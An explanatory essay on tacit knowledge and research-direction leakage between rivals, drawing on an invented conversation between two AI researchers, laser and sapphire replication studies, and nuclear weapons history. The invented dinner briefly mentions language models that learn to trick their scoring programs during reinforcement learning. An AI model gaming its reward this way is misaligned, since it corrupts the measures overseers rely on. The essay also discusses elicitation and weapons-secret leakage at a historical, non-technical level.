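# What rival scientists give away by talking: tacit knowledge, hints and research direction

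## What a conversation can carry when nothing is handed over

Scientists who work for rival states or companies often talk to one another at conferences, in meetings their governments arrange, and over dinner. Their employers worry about what they reveal. A loss of this kind is harder to recognize than the theft of a drawing or computer file, because the listener may learn more about how to build a bomb, a fusion reactor or an AI system even though nobody hands anything over. People disagree about how much listeners learn this way, and the answer bears on whether rivals can risk discussing the dangers of the machines they are competing to build.

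In an invented case, Ruth and Pavel build large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for two competing laboratories. Both laboratories train their models in two main stages. In pre-training, the laboratory has the model repeatedly predict the next word in an enormous body of text and adjusts it slightly after each prediction. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the laboratory gives the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts it to make high-scoring behavior more common. This training produces a very long list of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research organization RAND, describes the weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities.

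Pavel and Ruth meet at a conference dinner. Pavel mentions that his team wants to train models on jobs that would take a person a whole day, and that the training keeps collapsing. Ruth says that hers did too, until last year. He asks whether her team cuts the long jobs into short pieces and scores each piece, and she says they gave that up in the spring. He asks how many practice jobs it takes, and she says thousands, not millions. When he asks where the jobs come from, she says she would rather not go into that. She asks whether his models also learn to trick the scoring program. He says they sometimes do, though less since his team threw out the sloppier jobs. They talk about scoring for twenty minutes, and she never brings up the size of the model.

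Pavel learns several things from the conversation. Training on day-long jobs works in at least one laboratory, so his own team's failures don't mean that it can't be done. Cutting up the jobs is probably a dead end. He can afford thousands of practice jobs. The trouble seems to lie in the scoring, and Ruth's employer apparently cares about keeping the source of the jobs quiet. Ruth learns less. Pavel's laboratory is perhaps a year behind hers on this problem, but it made its scoring harder to trick by throwing out bad jobs, which her team may not have tried. Neither has seen the other's code. Pavel still cannot do what Ruth's team does, because he doesn't know how they keep a training run from collapsing, and Ruth might not be able to explain it.

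Much of what passed between them consisted of algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for training or running AI systems, as distinct from the finished model's weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) include both the idea and the practical know-how needed to carry it out. Someone who learns a method has no model to run immediately, as a thief who takes the weights would, but if he can build models, he can use the method in every one he builds afterward.

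Weights are also far too large to say aloud, while methods vary widely in length. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention training systems that take tens of thousands of lines of code. They also list a trick, long since public, of adding the words "let's think step by step" to a question, which changes how some models respond. Other methods fall in between. For example, a researcher could explain in ten seconds over dinner that developers with a fixed amount of computing power often did better to use more data and a smaller model, a finding that is also public now.

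Participants in the workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in May 2025 thought that even the attention mechanism, the central idea in most current language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A year earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had gone further in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He claimed that people could get such secrets at any San Francisco party, without a dramatic spying operation. These are opinions about how easily methods leak, and they don't establish how much a leak is worth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expressly decline to put a figure on the loss of any particular method.

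### Explicit and tacit knowledge

The distinction that the whole argument turns on comes from the study of science, and two sociologists applied it to nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, an article that MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), define explicit knowledge as information or instructions that people can formulate in words or symbols. They can therefore store it, copy it and pass it on by impersonal means, such as documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has formulated completely, and that perhaps nobody can, so that impersonal means alone will not carry it. Their everyday example is riding a bicycle. Most people can do it and hardly anyone could write down how, and parents teach it by showing the child and then putting up with a lot of wobbling. (They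 go on to argue, from the history of weapons programs, that bomb design depends on knowledge of this kind.)

The definition covers two different kinds of know-how, one of which is tacit only because nobody has written it down. In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) retells a story that the head of Iran's atomic energy organization told on television. Iran had the materials it needed to make centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but a significant number of them went out of balance and disintegrated. The engineers eventually found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands instead of wearing fabric gloves. At 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute, a trace of sweat is enough to destroy the machine. Carrigan estimates that Iran lost a number of centrifuges and "probably weeks" of work.

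She offers this as a case of tacit knowledge, and by the definition it is one. But a foreign engineer could have passed it on in a sentence, which no one can do with a sense of balance. So it matters a great deal whether Ruth's colleagues' knack for keeping a training run from failing is more like the gloves or the bicycle. It could well be some of each, and an outsider has no easy way to tell.

### What passes, and by what route

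The least a conversation can convey is an existence proof, the knowledge that someone has done something and so that it can be done, without any knowledge of how. MacKenzie returns to the example of the bicycle, where a child who has watched an older sister ride still has to learn how, but won't conclude after a few falls that riding is impossibly hard. Similarly, a laboratory that knows a result is possible is more likely to keep trying, and whoever holds its budget is more willing to keep paying.

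A conversation can also give away research direction. Ruth might name an approach that works, or one that failed. Knowledge of what a group tried without success is called negative knowledge, and it is hard to find in print because researchers have little reason to publish their failures. A hint is a partial disclosure that narrows the set of approaches the hearer needs to try. Simple arithmetic shows how much hints can differ. Suppose Pavel's team is considering eight approaches, exactly one of which works, and needs a month to test each. If the team tests them one at a time in random order, it will finish after four and a half months on average.

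| What Ruth lets slip | Average time to find the right approach | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 months | none |
| One approach that fails | 4 months | 0.5 months |
| That the answer is among a certain four | 2.5 months | 2 months |
| The approach that works | 1 month | 3.5 months |

An existence proof saves nothing in this calculation unless the team would otherwise have given up, in which case it is worth more than any of the rest. The calculation also assumes that a month of testing is enough to show whether an approach works. If the right approach works only for people practiced in it, Pavel's team may test it, fail, and rule it out. A hint also saves money but no time for a laboratory that can afford to test all eight approaches at once.

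A rough magnitude ("thousands, not millions") helps in a similar way, since it lets Pavel judge whether the attempt is within his means and where to start. The speaker's sense of what is important is vaguer but can be worth as much. Pavel can guess from the twenty minutes on scoring where Ruth's laboratory puts its effort. Research-direction leakage is the disclosure of which approaches a group pursues, trusts or has dropped. Practical skill is the hardest to pass on in conversation. Pavel might pick it up by sitting next to Ruth for some months, but he won't get it over one dinner, except for any part of it that is like the gloves.

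Ruth stated only some of this outright. She volunteered that her team's training had once collapsed too. She revealed the dead end and the magnitude when answering questions, where the other person picks the subject and the speaker has less time to consider what she is giving away. Her own question was also revealing, because a researcher who asks whether other people's models trick their scoring programs has very likely seen her own do it. Her emphasis gave hints too, and her refusal to discuss one topic drew attention to it because she had talked freely about everything else.

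Pavel can misread these last signals. Ruth's employer may routinely forbid any talk about data, in which case her refusal means nothing. Or she may have just read a paper about models that cheat. Even a plain answer can mislead him if her team abandoned the cut-up jobs because of a bug of its own.

A trained questioner will do better than Pavel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe elicitation, an intelligence technique in which the questioner steers a seemingly innocent conversation so that the other person discloses things without noticing. They consider AI researchers especially vulnerable to it. People in the field value open discussion, and a researcher may not know which technical details her employer considers protected and which she could publish.

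### Measuring the loss in time

The information that matters here is capability-relevant, meaning that it lets the hearer build a stronger system, or build it sooner or more cheaply. Time is a better measure of it than the number of facts Pavel took home, since one fact may be worth more than all the others together. Lead time is how long a rival needs to match what the leader can do now, and leakage is how much a disclosure shortens that time.

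The record of weapons programs gives some support for measuring what careless talk gives away by the time it saves a rival. In 2013 Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, judged that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop an illicit nuclear program, but the program will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that average rate, a secret that halves the computing power a laboratory needs is worth roughly eight months of the field's progress in methods. This figure is too crude to measure the loss from any one conversation, because a better method may help a rival that is short of chips or engineers less, or more, than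 the average suggests.

Any figure for time saved also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Ruth names which of the eight approaches works, she gives away three and a half months compared with a search in which Pavel's team gets no outside help. But if an engineer from her laboratory was going to join Pavel's a month later and bring the same news, the dinner saved his team less than a month. This smaller figure is the added leakage, meaning what the rival learns from a conversation beyond what it would have learned in time by other routes. It can be zero if the team was waiting for chips all along. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a related idea, the shelf life of a method, which depends on how soon something better replaces it and how soon another party discovers it independently. They think the advantage lasts only weeks for some methods and years for others.

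What someone learns from a conversation depends as much on the hearer as on the speaker. In *Absorptive Capacity*, a study of companies, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used the title phrase for a firm's ability to recognize valuable outside knowledge, take it in and make money from it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, including basic skills and a shared language. A waiter who overheard the whole dinner would have learned nothing useful, but Pavel learned a lot because he had been failing at the same problem for months.

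Between rival laboratories or states, absorptive capacity has to include resources as well as understanding. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training recipe is of little use to someone without the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, although that person might sell it to someone who has them. Their example of a technique that a group with those resources could use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the laboratory trains the model toward the ones they prefer. A group that obtained this technique before its inventors published it could have made every language model it later trained much more usable, even though it would have had no new model to run.

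Absorptive capacity therefore has two opposing effects on how much a hint gives away. A more capable listener learns more from the hint, but would also have reached the same point sooner without it. A laboratory one month behind will understand every hint but gain a month at most, while one ten years behind will hardly understand what it hears. A laboratory somewhere in between probably gains the most, because it is close enough to understand the hints and still has a long search ahead.

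### Three views of the matter

People who accept all of these definitions can still disagree about how much a conversation gives away. Some think it gives away little, because the skill that makes a method work comes only from practice or from working beside people who have it. Others think a hint can reveal most of the secret, because most of the effort in research goes into finding out what to try. Still others hold that the rival learns the same things anyway, from papers, products, new staff and its own experiments, so a conversation hardly changes when it catches up.

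The three views differ on four points. The first is what hints were worth in past weapons and fusion programs, and the second is how much AI laboratories can infer about one another from scraps like those Pavel collected. The third is what people reveal by the questions they ask, which makes talks harder to plan because it is difficult to hold a conversation without questions. The fourth is whether researchers can discuss how to make an AI system safe without also discussing how to make it more capable. Ruth's question about models that trick their scoring programs was about safety, but a good answer would also help either laboratory train a stronger model.

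## The view that talk carries little because skill is learned by working together

People who think scientists give away little by talking would tell Ruth's employer not to worry, since Pavel went home without her team's skill. Their evidence comes mostly from laboratories, and seldom from dinner conversations. These laboratories had articles, diagrams and, in one case, stolen bomb plans, but still struggled to make the thing work.

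### The laser that nobody built from paper

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the British sociologist Harry Collins followed a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, as it spread from a Canadian defense laboratory to Britain. He chose it partly because it was easy to tell whether one worked. The Canadians had one running early in 1968, kept it secret for two years and announced it in 1970. The laser was neither large nor expensive, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

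In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. They could consult journal articles, preprints and internal reports. Several people had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but he met nobody who had succeeded. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not explain why theirs failed, and gave up.

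The laboratories that learned to build the laser did so through contact with a laboratory that already could. Collins traced twelve of these links across Britain and North America. In four, somebody moved to another laboratory for a longer stay, and the rest depended on visits and telephone calls. Visitors often went home, built a laser that failed, and then called or came back. How many visits they needed depended partly on what they already knew and partly on luck.

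Scientists copying the laser also had to learn from someone who had built one. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. He wrote in *Changing Order* (1985) that everyone who copied the laser got a crucial part of the knowledge from "personal contact and discussion."

Secrecy explains some of this. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always proves you have done the work but never includes enough detail for anyone else to do it. Scientists at some laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors who didn't know what to ask missed a lot. But generous hosts also left things out, because they did not fully understand their own machine. One developer had four conflicting theories of how it worked.

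Collins gave an example many years later in Physics Today's *Q&A*. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, but the lead up to the top electrode would then be too long for the laser to work. A person who had visited another laboratory would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

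### Three weeks for one measurement

The skill in Collins's other case took much longer to pass on. For about twenty years, physicists at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire has a very high quality factor, or Q, which measures how long a crystal keeps ringing after it starts vibrating. They claimed values of up to 400 million at room temperature. Other physicists wanted sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, and groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement. Collins (2001) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999.

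The Russians had published a fair amount about their method, including a book that came out in English. The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, makes it vibrate and watches the vibration die away. The book contained at least two of the tricks. One was a film of fat, such as pork fat, which it mentioned as important where the thread touched the crystal. The other was a very short thread, shown in a drawing that a reader could easily have taken for a schematic.

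In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterward a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow group then spent three weeks on a crystal that Checkhov had left with them, tried twenty ways of hanging it and reached only about 20 million. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal wasn't as good as he had told them. He returned with another crystal in the summer of 1999. They spent 90 hours in the laboratory in a week, and the reading passed 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

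That makes three weeks of face-to-face work, spread over about a year, for experienced physicists to learn one measurement. They learned mostly by watching. Checkhov would go on making tiny changes for days when the Glasgow group would have accepted the first number that came out the same several times. He pumped air out of the chamber for half as long as they did on trial runs, and so could do more of them. He hung the crystal from fine Chinese silk thread, where they had used steel piano wire, and sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear. (Only some people turned out to have the right skin for this, and the Glasgow notebooks record a switch from "George-grease" back to "Fred-grease.")

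### What the papers left out

From cases like these, Collins listed five kinds of knowledge that scientists can pass on in person but that papers do not convey. He did not ask which of them scientists could pass on by talking, without a laboratory visit, but his descriptions suggest the answers in the last column.

| Kind of knowledge | Why paper does not carry it | Example | Could someone simply say it? |
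|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The author hides it, or the journal has no room for it | How much air to pump out before a trial run | Yes, if willing |
| Mismatched salience | The two sides attend to different things, so one doesn't mention it and the other doesn't ask | The length of the thread | Yes, once either side brings it up |
| Ostensive | Learners have to see it or feel it | How much grease is enough | Only roughly |
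| Unrecognized | The expert does it without knowing that it matters | Keeping the laser's capacitor close to the electrode | Not until somebody notices |
| Uncognized or uncognizable | People can do it without knowing how they do it | Speaking one's native language acceptably | No |

Real cases don't fit neatly into these five kinds. Collins was unsure whether the pumping and the length of the thread belonged under concealed knowledge or mismatched salience, and he put the greasing under three headings. The last kind played no major part in the sapphire case, because both groups already shared the language of their science. Still, an expert could tell another scientist two of the five kinds in a sentence, and could put a third into words as soon as he noticed what he was doing.

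### Bomb designers and their judgment

MacKenzie and Spinardi applied the argument to nuclear weapons, the best-funded case there is. Their study addresses a possible objection, that lasers and sapphire crystals are delicate and a government-backed project would succeed through sheer resources. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers and the computing experts who supported them. They kept to unclassified matters and asked how people went about designing a weapon.

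The designers did not fully trust their computer programs, which simulated nuclear explosions and were up to a million lines long. One said the programs accounted for 95 percent of the physics at best and sometimes only half. Designers thought a prediction was pretty good if the measured force of the explosion came within 25 percent of it. They relied on what they called judgment to decide which results to believe, and older designers passed it on to younger ones as they worked together. Interviewees said a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried to write everything down in a classified textbook and found that he couldn't. By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

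Many of these designers feared a ban on the nuclear tests their judgment depended on, which gave them a reason to say that nothing could replace testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, and also that their interviewees worked on highly refined weapons, where small errors matter more than in crude ones. So they turned to the record of countries that built a bomb after the United States.

The Soviet atomic project suggests that having the plans and the nuclear material is not enough to copy a bomb quickly. Soviet scientists set out to copy the American plutonium bomb using a detailed description from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union. They still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for seventy people for the first weapons laboratory. Officials questioned why he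 needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number.

| Program | Development began | First test | Approximate years | Contact with people from an earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None existed |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No |

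The dates, from MacKenzie and Spinardi's comparison, fit the claim that each country had to learn the skill again. They fit less well with the claim that personal contact speeds the learning. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos and, like the Soviet Union, began by copying the American bomb. Yet it took longer than the Soviet Union, which had only Fuchs's documents. Stalin gave the work enormous priority, which may explain the difference. The countries differed in so many ways besides skill that the table can't show how much skill mattered.

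More direct evidence comes from inside the United States. The Livermore laboratory in California opened in 1952, and its cleared staff could read whatever Los Alamos had written down. Few of them had designed a weapon before, and bad relations between the two laboratories made it difficult to work together. Livermore's first two tests fizzled, and one left the tower that had held the bomb still standing. The laboratory had no success until March 1955. But Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos, so its failures show how hard it was to design something new at least as much as they show the limits of learning from documents.

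MacKenzie and Spinardi also report that, as far as anyone knows, the first test of every overseas program worked, which counts against their view. If judgment comes only from years beside an experienced designer, some of these newcomers should have failed. They may have succeeded because they chose cautious designs, which needed less judgment, and took their time.

Pakistan is a similar case, though it reportedly received even more help. Dennis cites news reports that China gave it blueprints for a bomb in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two bombs. If the reports are right, he thinks this did little to speed Pakistan up, because its engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb.

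From this MacKenzie and Spinardi drew their best-known conclusion, that the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If everyone stopped designing and building bombs for about two generations, the textbook physics would survive, but the designers' judgment would be lost because the people who had it would die without training successors. A later government could build the bomb again, but would have to work out for itself much of what the first designers had learned.

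They conceded that a later program would know from earlier ones how hard the task is, that it could borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and from other military work, and that there might be simpler ways to make a crude weapon that works. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi went a little further and allowed that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. The first concession is awkward for the view that talk gives little away, since a scientist can reveal how hard a task was in a single remark.

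Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that materials and documents don't make a biological weapons program succeed unless its managers let people work together long enough to build up skill and share it. Secret programs tend to make this harder by dividing staff into groups that aren't allowed to talk to one another. If colleagues have trouble passing on a skill under those conditions, a foreigner who meets one of them at a conference should learn very little of it.

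### Three physicists and a library

The best-known evidence against this view is the Nth Country Experiment, an American project named after the unknown next country to get the bomb. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), officials wanted to know whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could design a credible one from unclassified sources. Livermore chose three young physicists with recent doctorates, who worked on the problem part-time from 1964 to 1967. A weapons designer eventually told them that their bomb, if built, would have made "a pretty impressive bang," of about the same order as the Hiroshima explosion.

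Three beginners designed a bomb in three years with no apprenticeship. This is a serious problem for the strong claim that nobody can design one without learning from people who have done it. One of the three later pointed out that they had one advantage over the wartime scientists, which was knowing that a bomb could work.

They also had some help that a real country might not get. When they wanted to test an idea, they described the test in writing, and an intermediary took the description to experienced bomb designers, whose names the three never learned. The designers calculated the result and sent it back. One reading is that these answers stood in for experiments a real country would have run itself, so the three were working from books and measurements. Another is that the answers also conveyed the designers' judgment. On that reading, personal skill was still important, but it passed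 between people who never met, through written questions and answers, which hardly supports the idea that conversation is harmless.

A paper design also leaves most of the work undone. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave the first recruits at Los Alamos a course of lectures that, as MacKenzie and Spinardi point out, already contained the basic idea of the bomb. The previous autumn's plan had provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered around 3,000. Some had come to purify plutonium, and many others worked on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple. For instance, the physicists had assumed that the military could supply a suitable gun for one of the designs, but they ended up developing it largely themselves.

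Even experienced factories couldn't work from drawings alone. When a part arrived slightly scratched, somebody had to decide whether the scratch mattered, and in the late 1980s Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon. According to one account quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi, documentation "has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication," and workers learned to bridge the gaps. So the experiment provides evidence about design but very little about manufacturing. Nautilus concludes from it that a country's real difficulty is getting plutonium or uranium. That may be true, but the three physicists never had to make any part of their bomb.

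The case for tacit knowledge also weakens over time, because manufacturers gradually build the skill into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work, but now a laboratory buys a machine and trains people to use it. Similarly, in the 1930s, groups that wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often could not build one without somebody from the Berkeley laboratory that invented it, however many papers Berkeley published. Today a company can buy a modern accelerator. Buyers still need some skill, though. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that Iraq, which was good at buying nuclear equipment, needed time to learn to run it.

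### How much contact it took

Nearly all of this evidence compares documents with people. It shows that documents often fail where personal contact succeeds, but it doesn't show that conversation gives little away, because conversation is a form of personal contact. In the laser study, discussion and telephone calls were among the things that worked. None of the studies had a group that could talk with the experts at length but never see the equipment, so they provide only some clues about how much skill talk alone could have passed on.

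Sometimes a few seconds of talk would have been enough. One laser design needed electrodes with a particular curve, and the laboratory that developed it gave others the equations for the curve and the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found this impossible. It needed only to be told that the curve didn't have to be precise. Another British group had filed the shape roughly from templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked perfectly well. Collins estimated that the lack of cooperation wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

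The British laboratories missed this because they saw one another as competitors and shared little. Even when Collins told them who else was working on the laser, none of them got in touch. On this evidence, rivals can lose a lot by not talking to each other.

An American university group later worked from an unusually complete article, with scale drawings and part numbers. They first telephoned its authors to check the tolerances, and after the call they decided to make the electrodes from a different material and hire someone else to machine them. The call changed their plans even though they already had very detailed written instructions. Collins wrote before the outcome was known, so this doesn't show that the call made the laser work.

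A few days in Moscow also convinced the Glasgow physicists that the Russian results were genuine. They had not seen a single high reading, but they had seen how careful the Russians were. That belief kept them going through months of failure. Such trust makes an existence proof more useful, because a stranger's claim may not persuade anyone to spend another year on something that keeps failing.

The Glasgow leader said he trusted Checkhov because they had worked side by side, and a dinner probably would not have had the same effect. But Collins thought that information about difficulty could also help. He suggested that physicists publish how many months and attempts a result first took them, and how many attempts it still takes, so that others would know how long to persist. If that would help a reader in another laboratory, then Ruth helped Pavel when she told him that her team's training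 had kept collapsing until last year.

Other parts of the skill needed time at the bench. Nobody could tell the Glasgow group exactly how much grease to leave on the crystal, or how carefully to tighten the clamp that held the thread. The group still failed after two separate weeks with the Russians, and succeeded during the third. A bomb designer's judgment took years to develop. Carrigan found that countries have usually sent their own scientists abroad for training early in their nuclear programs, then brought them home. In South Africa, for example, five laboratory heads had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Governments pay for long stays like these for several reasons, including access to equipment, but they would need them less if conference conversations taught the same things. A state that wanted its rival to have a complicated safety device might likewise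 find that explaining it wasn't enough.

The argument from tacit knowledge is a strong reason to doubt that Pavel can now do what Ruth's team does. But what she told him can shorten the time he needs to learn the skill, so the argument is a much weaker reason to think she saved him only a few months.

The laser study also suggests that people with hands-on experience are the most likely to give such things away, because the informants who helped had built the laser themselves. An executive or diplomat who has only read a summary of a method will probably reveal little that a rival can use, even in a long meeting, but an engineer who spent last year making it work can reveal more in a phone call.

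## The view that a hint can be most of the secret

People who worry about hints accept that a rival's engineers will have to work out the details for themselves, but they think capable engineers usually can, once they know which idea to work on. On this view the idea is the hard part to find, and practice doesn't help a laboratory that is working on the wrong one. Yet the idea may be short enough to mention over dinner. In 1979, two physicists argued about this in private letters about the hydrogen bomb.

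### Ten letters about one idea

In March 1979 the Department of Energy persuaded an American judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article by Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. The ban lasted six months. The judge cited a sworn statement by Hans Bethe, an eminent physicist who had worked at Los Alamos during the war. Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at Livermore, believed that Bethe had signed it without seeing all the relevant information. Kidder suggested that they debate by letter, and he soon became the magazine's main witness. Morland (2002) published all ten letters in *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence*, including three that the government had kept secret until 2001.

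A country that can build an atomic bomb needs one more central idea to build a hydrogen bomb, and the two men argued about whether that idea was still secret. Kidder's first letter, on April 3, listed eight exhibits. They included reports from a trade magazine and the journal *Science*, a Japanese laboratory's annual report, an encyclopedia article by the physicist Edward Teller, and a card from an Indian atomic research center requesting copies of a paper. Another was an internal letter from 1977 in which Livermore's classification officer warned that German scientists already knew the idea. Much of this material went back to a Soviet physicist who had lectured openly in 1976, and Kidder argued that the idea hadn't been secret since.

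Bethe responded to each exhibit. The trade magazine described the idea but did not mention bombs, and *Science* mentioned bombs but did not describe the idea. He wrote that a foreigner who put the two together might see the connection, but would have to be "very astute." He added that the most creative scientists don't usually read much.

He also had two reasons to think that able people can miss the idea for years. The staff at Los Alamos, including Teller, knew about the physics in the Japanese report during the war, but it did not lead any of them to the hydrogen bomb. The French had competent scientists and badly wanted a hydrogen bomb, yet Bethe counted ten years between their first atomic test and their first hydrogen bomb. The gap was actually eight years, since France first tested an atomic bomb in 1960.

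Neither example is strong evidence. The Los Alamos staff had to finish a different bomb during the war. Kidder replied that the French delay could have had technical, scientific or political causes. He also pointed out that the French hadn't had the Soviet lectures to learn from, so their experience was a poor guide to what a country starting in 1979 would need.

### Where Bethe and Kidder differed

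On May 1 Kidder wrote that their disagreement was over whether anyone would collect the articles in one place, and what that person could work out from them together. He wrote that they agreed about what each article contained on its own.

That depended on who was reading, so Kidder imagined a reader, the "H-Bomb Study Group of Nation X." He argued that any country able to build an atomic bomb could cheaply hire physicists with the right training and have them search the fusion literature systematically, perhaps with a computer. The group would take a special interest in articles that openly described their subject as classified. Kidder saw no chance that it would overlook these articles, or that it would read them side by side and fail to see the answer. Three cabinet secretaries had sworn that the secret was vitally important, and he thought that if they were right, a foreign government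 was unlikely to leave the search to amateurs.

Bethe agreed that Kidder had found the source of the disagreement, and that some governments would probably set up a competent group. But he doubted that every country capable of doing so would be interested enough to try. West Germany and Japan might well find the idea, but they had decided against nuclear weapons. He worried more about countries such as South Africa and Argentina, whose scientists were competent but perhaps not quite good enough to find the main idea on their own. If they learned it from Morland's article, their governments might conclude that a hydrogen bomb was within reach and start a nuclear program they would not otherwise have pursued.

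The two men were therefore thinking of different listeners. Morland's article would reveal almost nothing new to Kidder's study group, which had already read everything, but it could reveal a lot to a government that hadn't started looking. Each man could have been right about different countries, though neither had evidence about how any particular government would react. Livermore's classification officer had asked in his 1977 letter whether releasing the idea would change the decisions of countries without nuclear weapons, and nobody in the correspondence could answer him.

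They also differed over speed. After reading the officer's letter, Bethe called it relevant but saw in it "a slow leak rather than a blow-out." He thought Morland's article would be a blow-out. The distinction matters to anyone who measures leakage by lead time, because a secret that foreign scientists are piecing together over several years still has some value until they finish.

Kidder, who argued for publication, also assumed that hints can reveal a great deal. He claimed that a few physicists could reconstruct the central idea of the hydrogen bomb from a handful of vague articles, none of which contained a design. If he was right, hints had already revealed the idea that Bethe wanted to protect. Kidder thought this mattered little because the real obstacle to building any nuclear weapon was getting the nuclear material. He added in June that a country would need a series of nuclear tests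 to develop a reliable hydrogen bomb, and that the tests could bring sanctions or even a military attack.

Bethe replied that these points were "well taken," but that he believed in defense in depth and wanted to keep the idea secret for as long as he could as a first line of defense. His answer is fair if a country must overcome the obstacles one after another, because each then adds to the delay. It is weaker if the country will spend five years getting the material anyway and can look for the idea in the meantime.

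In his last long letter, on July 25, Kidder returned to two exhibits that Bethe had found harmless or vague. The *Science* article gave an exact reference to a Soviet paper that described the idea, so a reader wouldn't need to be astute to make the connection. The text of the encyclopedia article gave nothing away, but its illustrations showed something that the government's own rules classified as secret. Bethe replied in a handwritten note that he still disagreed about the French, but "On exhibits 3 and 5, you are right."

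Bethe had conceded only that he had misjudged two documents, but Kidder took this as an admission that the secret had been public for years. Bethe stood by his French example and didn't withdraw his worry about governments that had yet to take an interest.

### Known ideas can still be worth pointing out

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named both of Bethe's worries in *Information Hazards* (2011). An idea hazard is a risk from spreading a general idea, even without a detailed specification, while a data hazard is a risk from spreading specific data, such as a blueprint. One of his examples of an idea hazard is the idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission, which may be all the guidance that "a suitably prepared developer" needs. The developer must already be prepared, which is much the same as having absorptive capacity.

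An attention hazard is a risk that comes from drawing attention to ideas or data that are already known. Bostrom argues that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and must find out which would work best, so pointing out a few especially promising ones shortens the search. He therefore thinks that discussing an idea can do further harm even after it is public.

This answers Kidder. A physicist in Buenos Aires could perhaps have found both the trade magazine and *Science* in a library, along with thousands of other articles, but he had no reason to put those two together. Researchers can give the same kind of hint even when they discuss only published work. Suppose Ruth and Pavel both see two hundred new papers a month, and Ruth mentions that one of them is worth reading twice. She has told him nothing that isn't public, but he may now spend his week on the right paper.

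Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. Kidder had made the same complaint about the lawsuit. In its sworn statements, the government had confirmed that Morland was on the right track and had told the world that a man with only an undergraduate degree in economics had found the secret. Kidder wrote that if the government was going to lose, it would have done better to allow publication without comment. Bethe thought that a government that followed this advice as a rule would have to let anyone publish a major military secret, for fear that objecting would make things worse.

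Bostrom was compiling a catalogue of possible harms, and he says he won't try to determine how common or serious they are. So he explains how a hint could matter but gives no evidence that hints often do.

### Secrets a few lines long

The strongest claims that AI secrets are both small and valuable come from people who have worked inside the leading laboratories. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that many key algorithmic secrets could be passed on in a short conversation. He thought that protecting their methods could give American laboratories an advantage equivalent to ten to a hundred times as much computing power. By comparison, he estimated that American limits on chip exports had perhaps tripled the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories.

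He also estimated that better methods make computing power about three times as effective each year. At that pace, a tenfold advantage is two years of progress, and a hundredfold advantage is four. But these figures cover everything a leading group of laboratories might learn over several years, and he did not estimate how much one researcher could give away in an evening.

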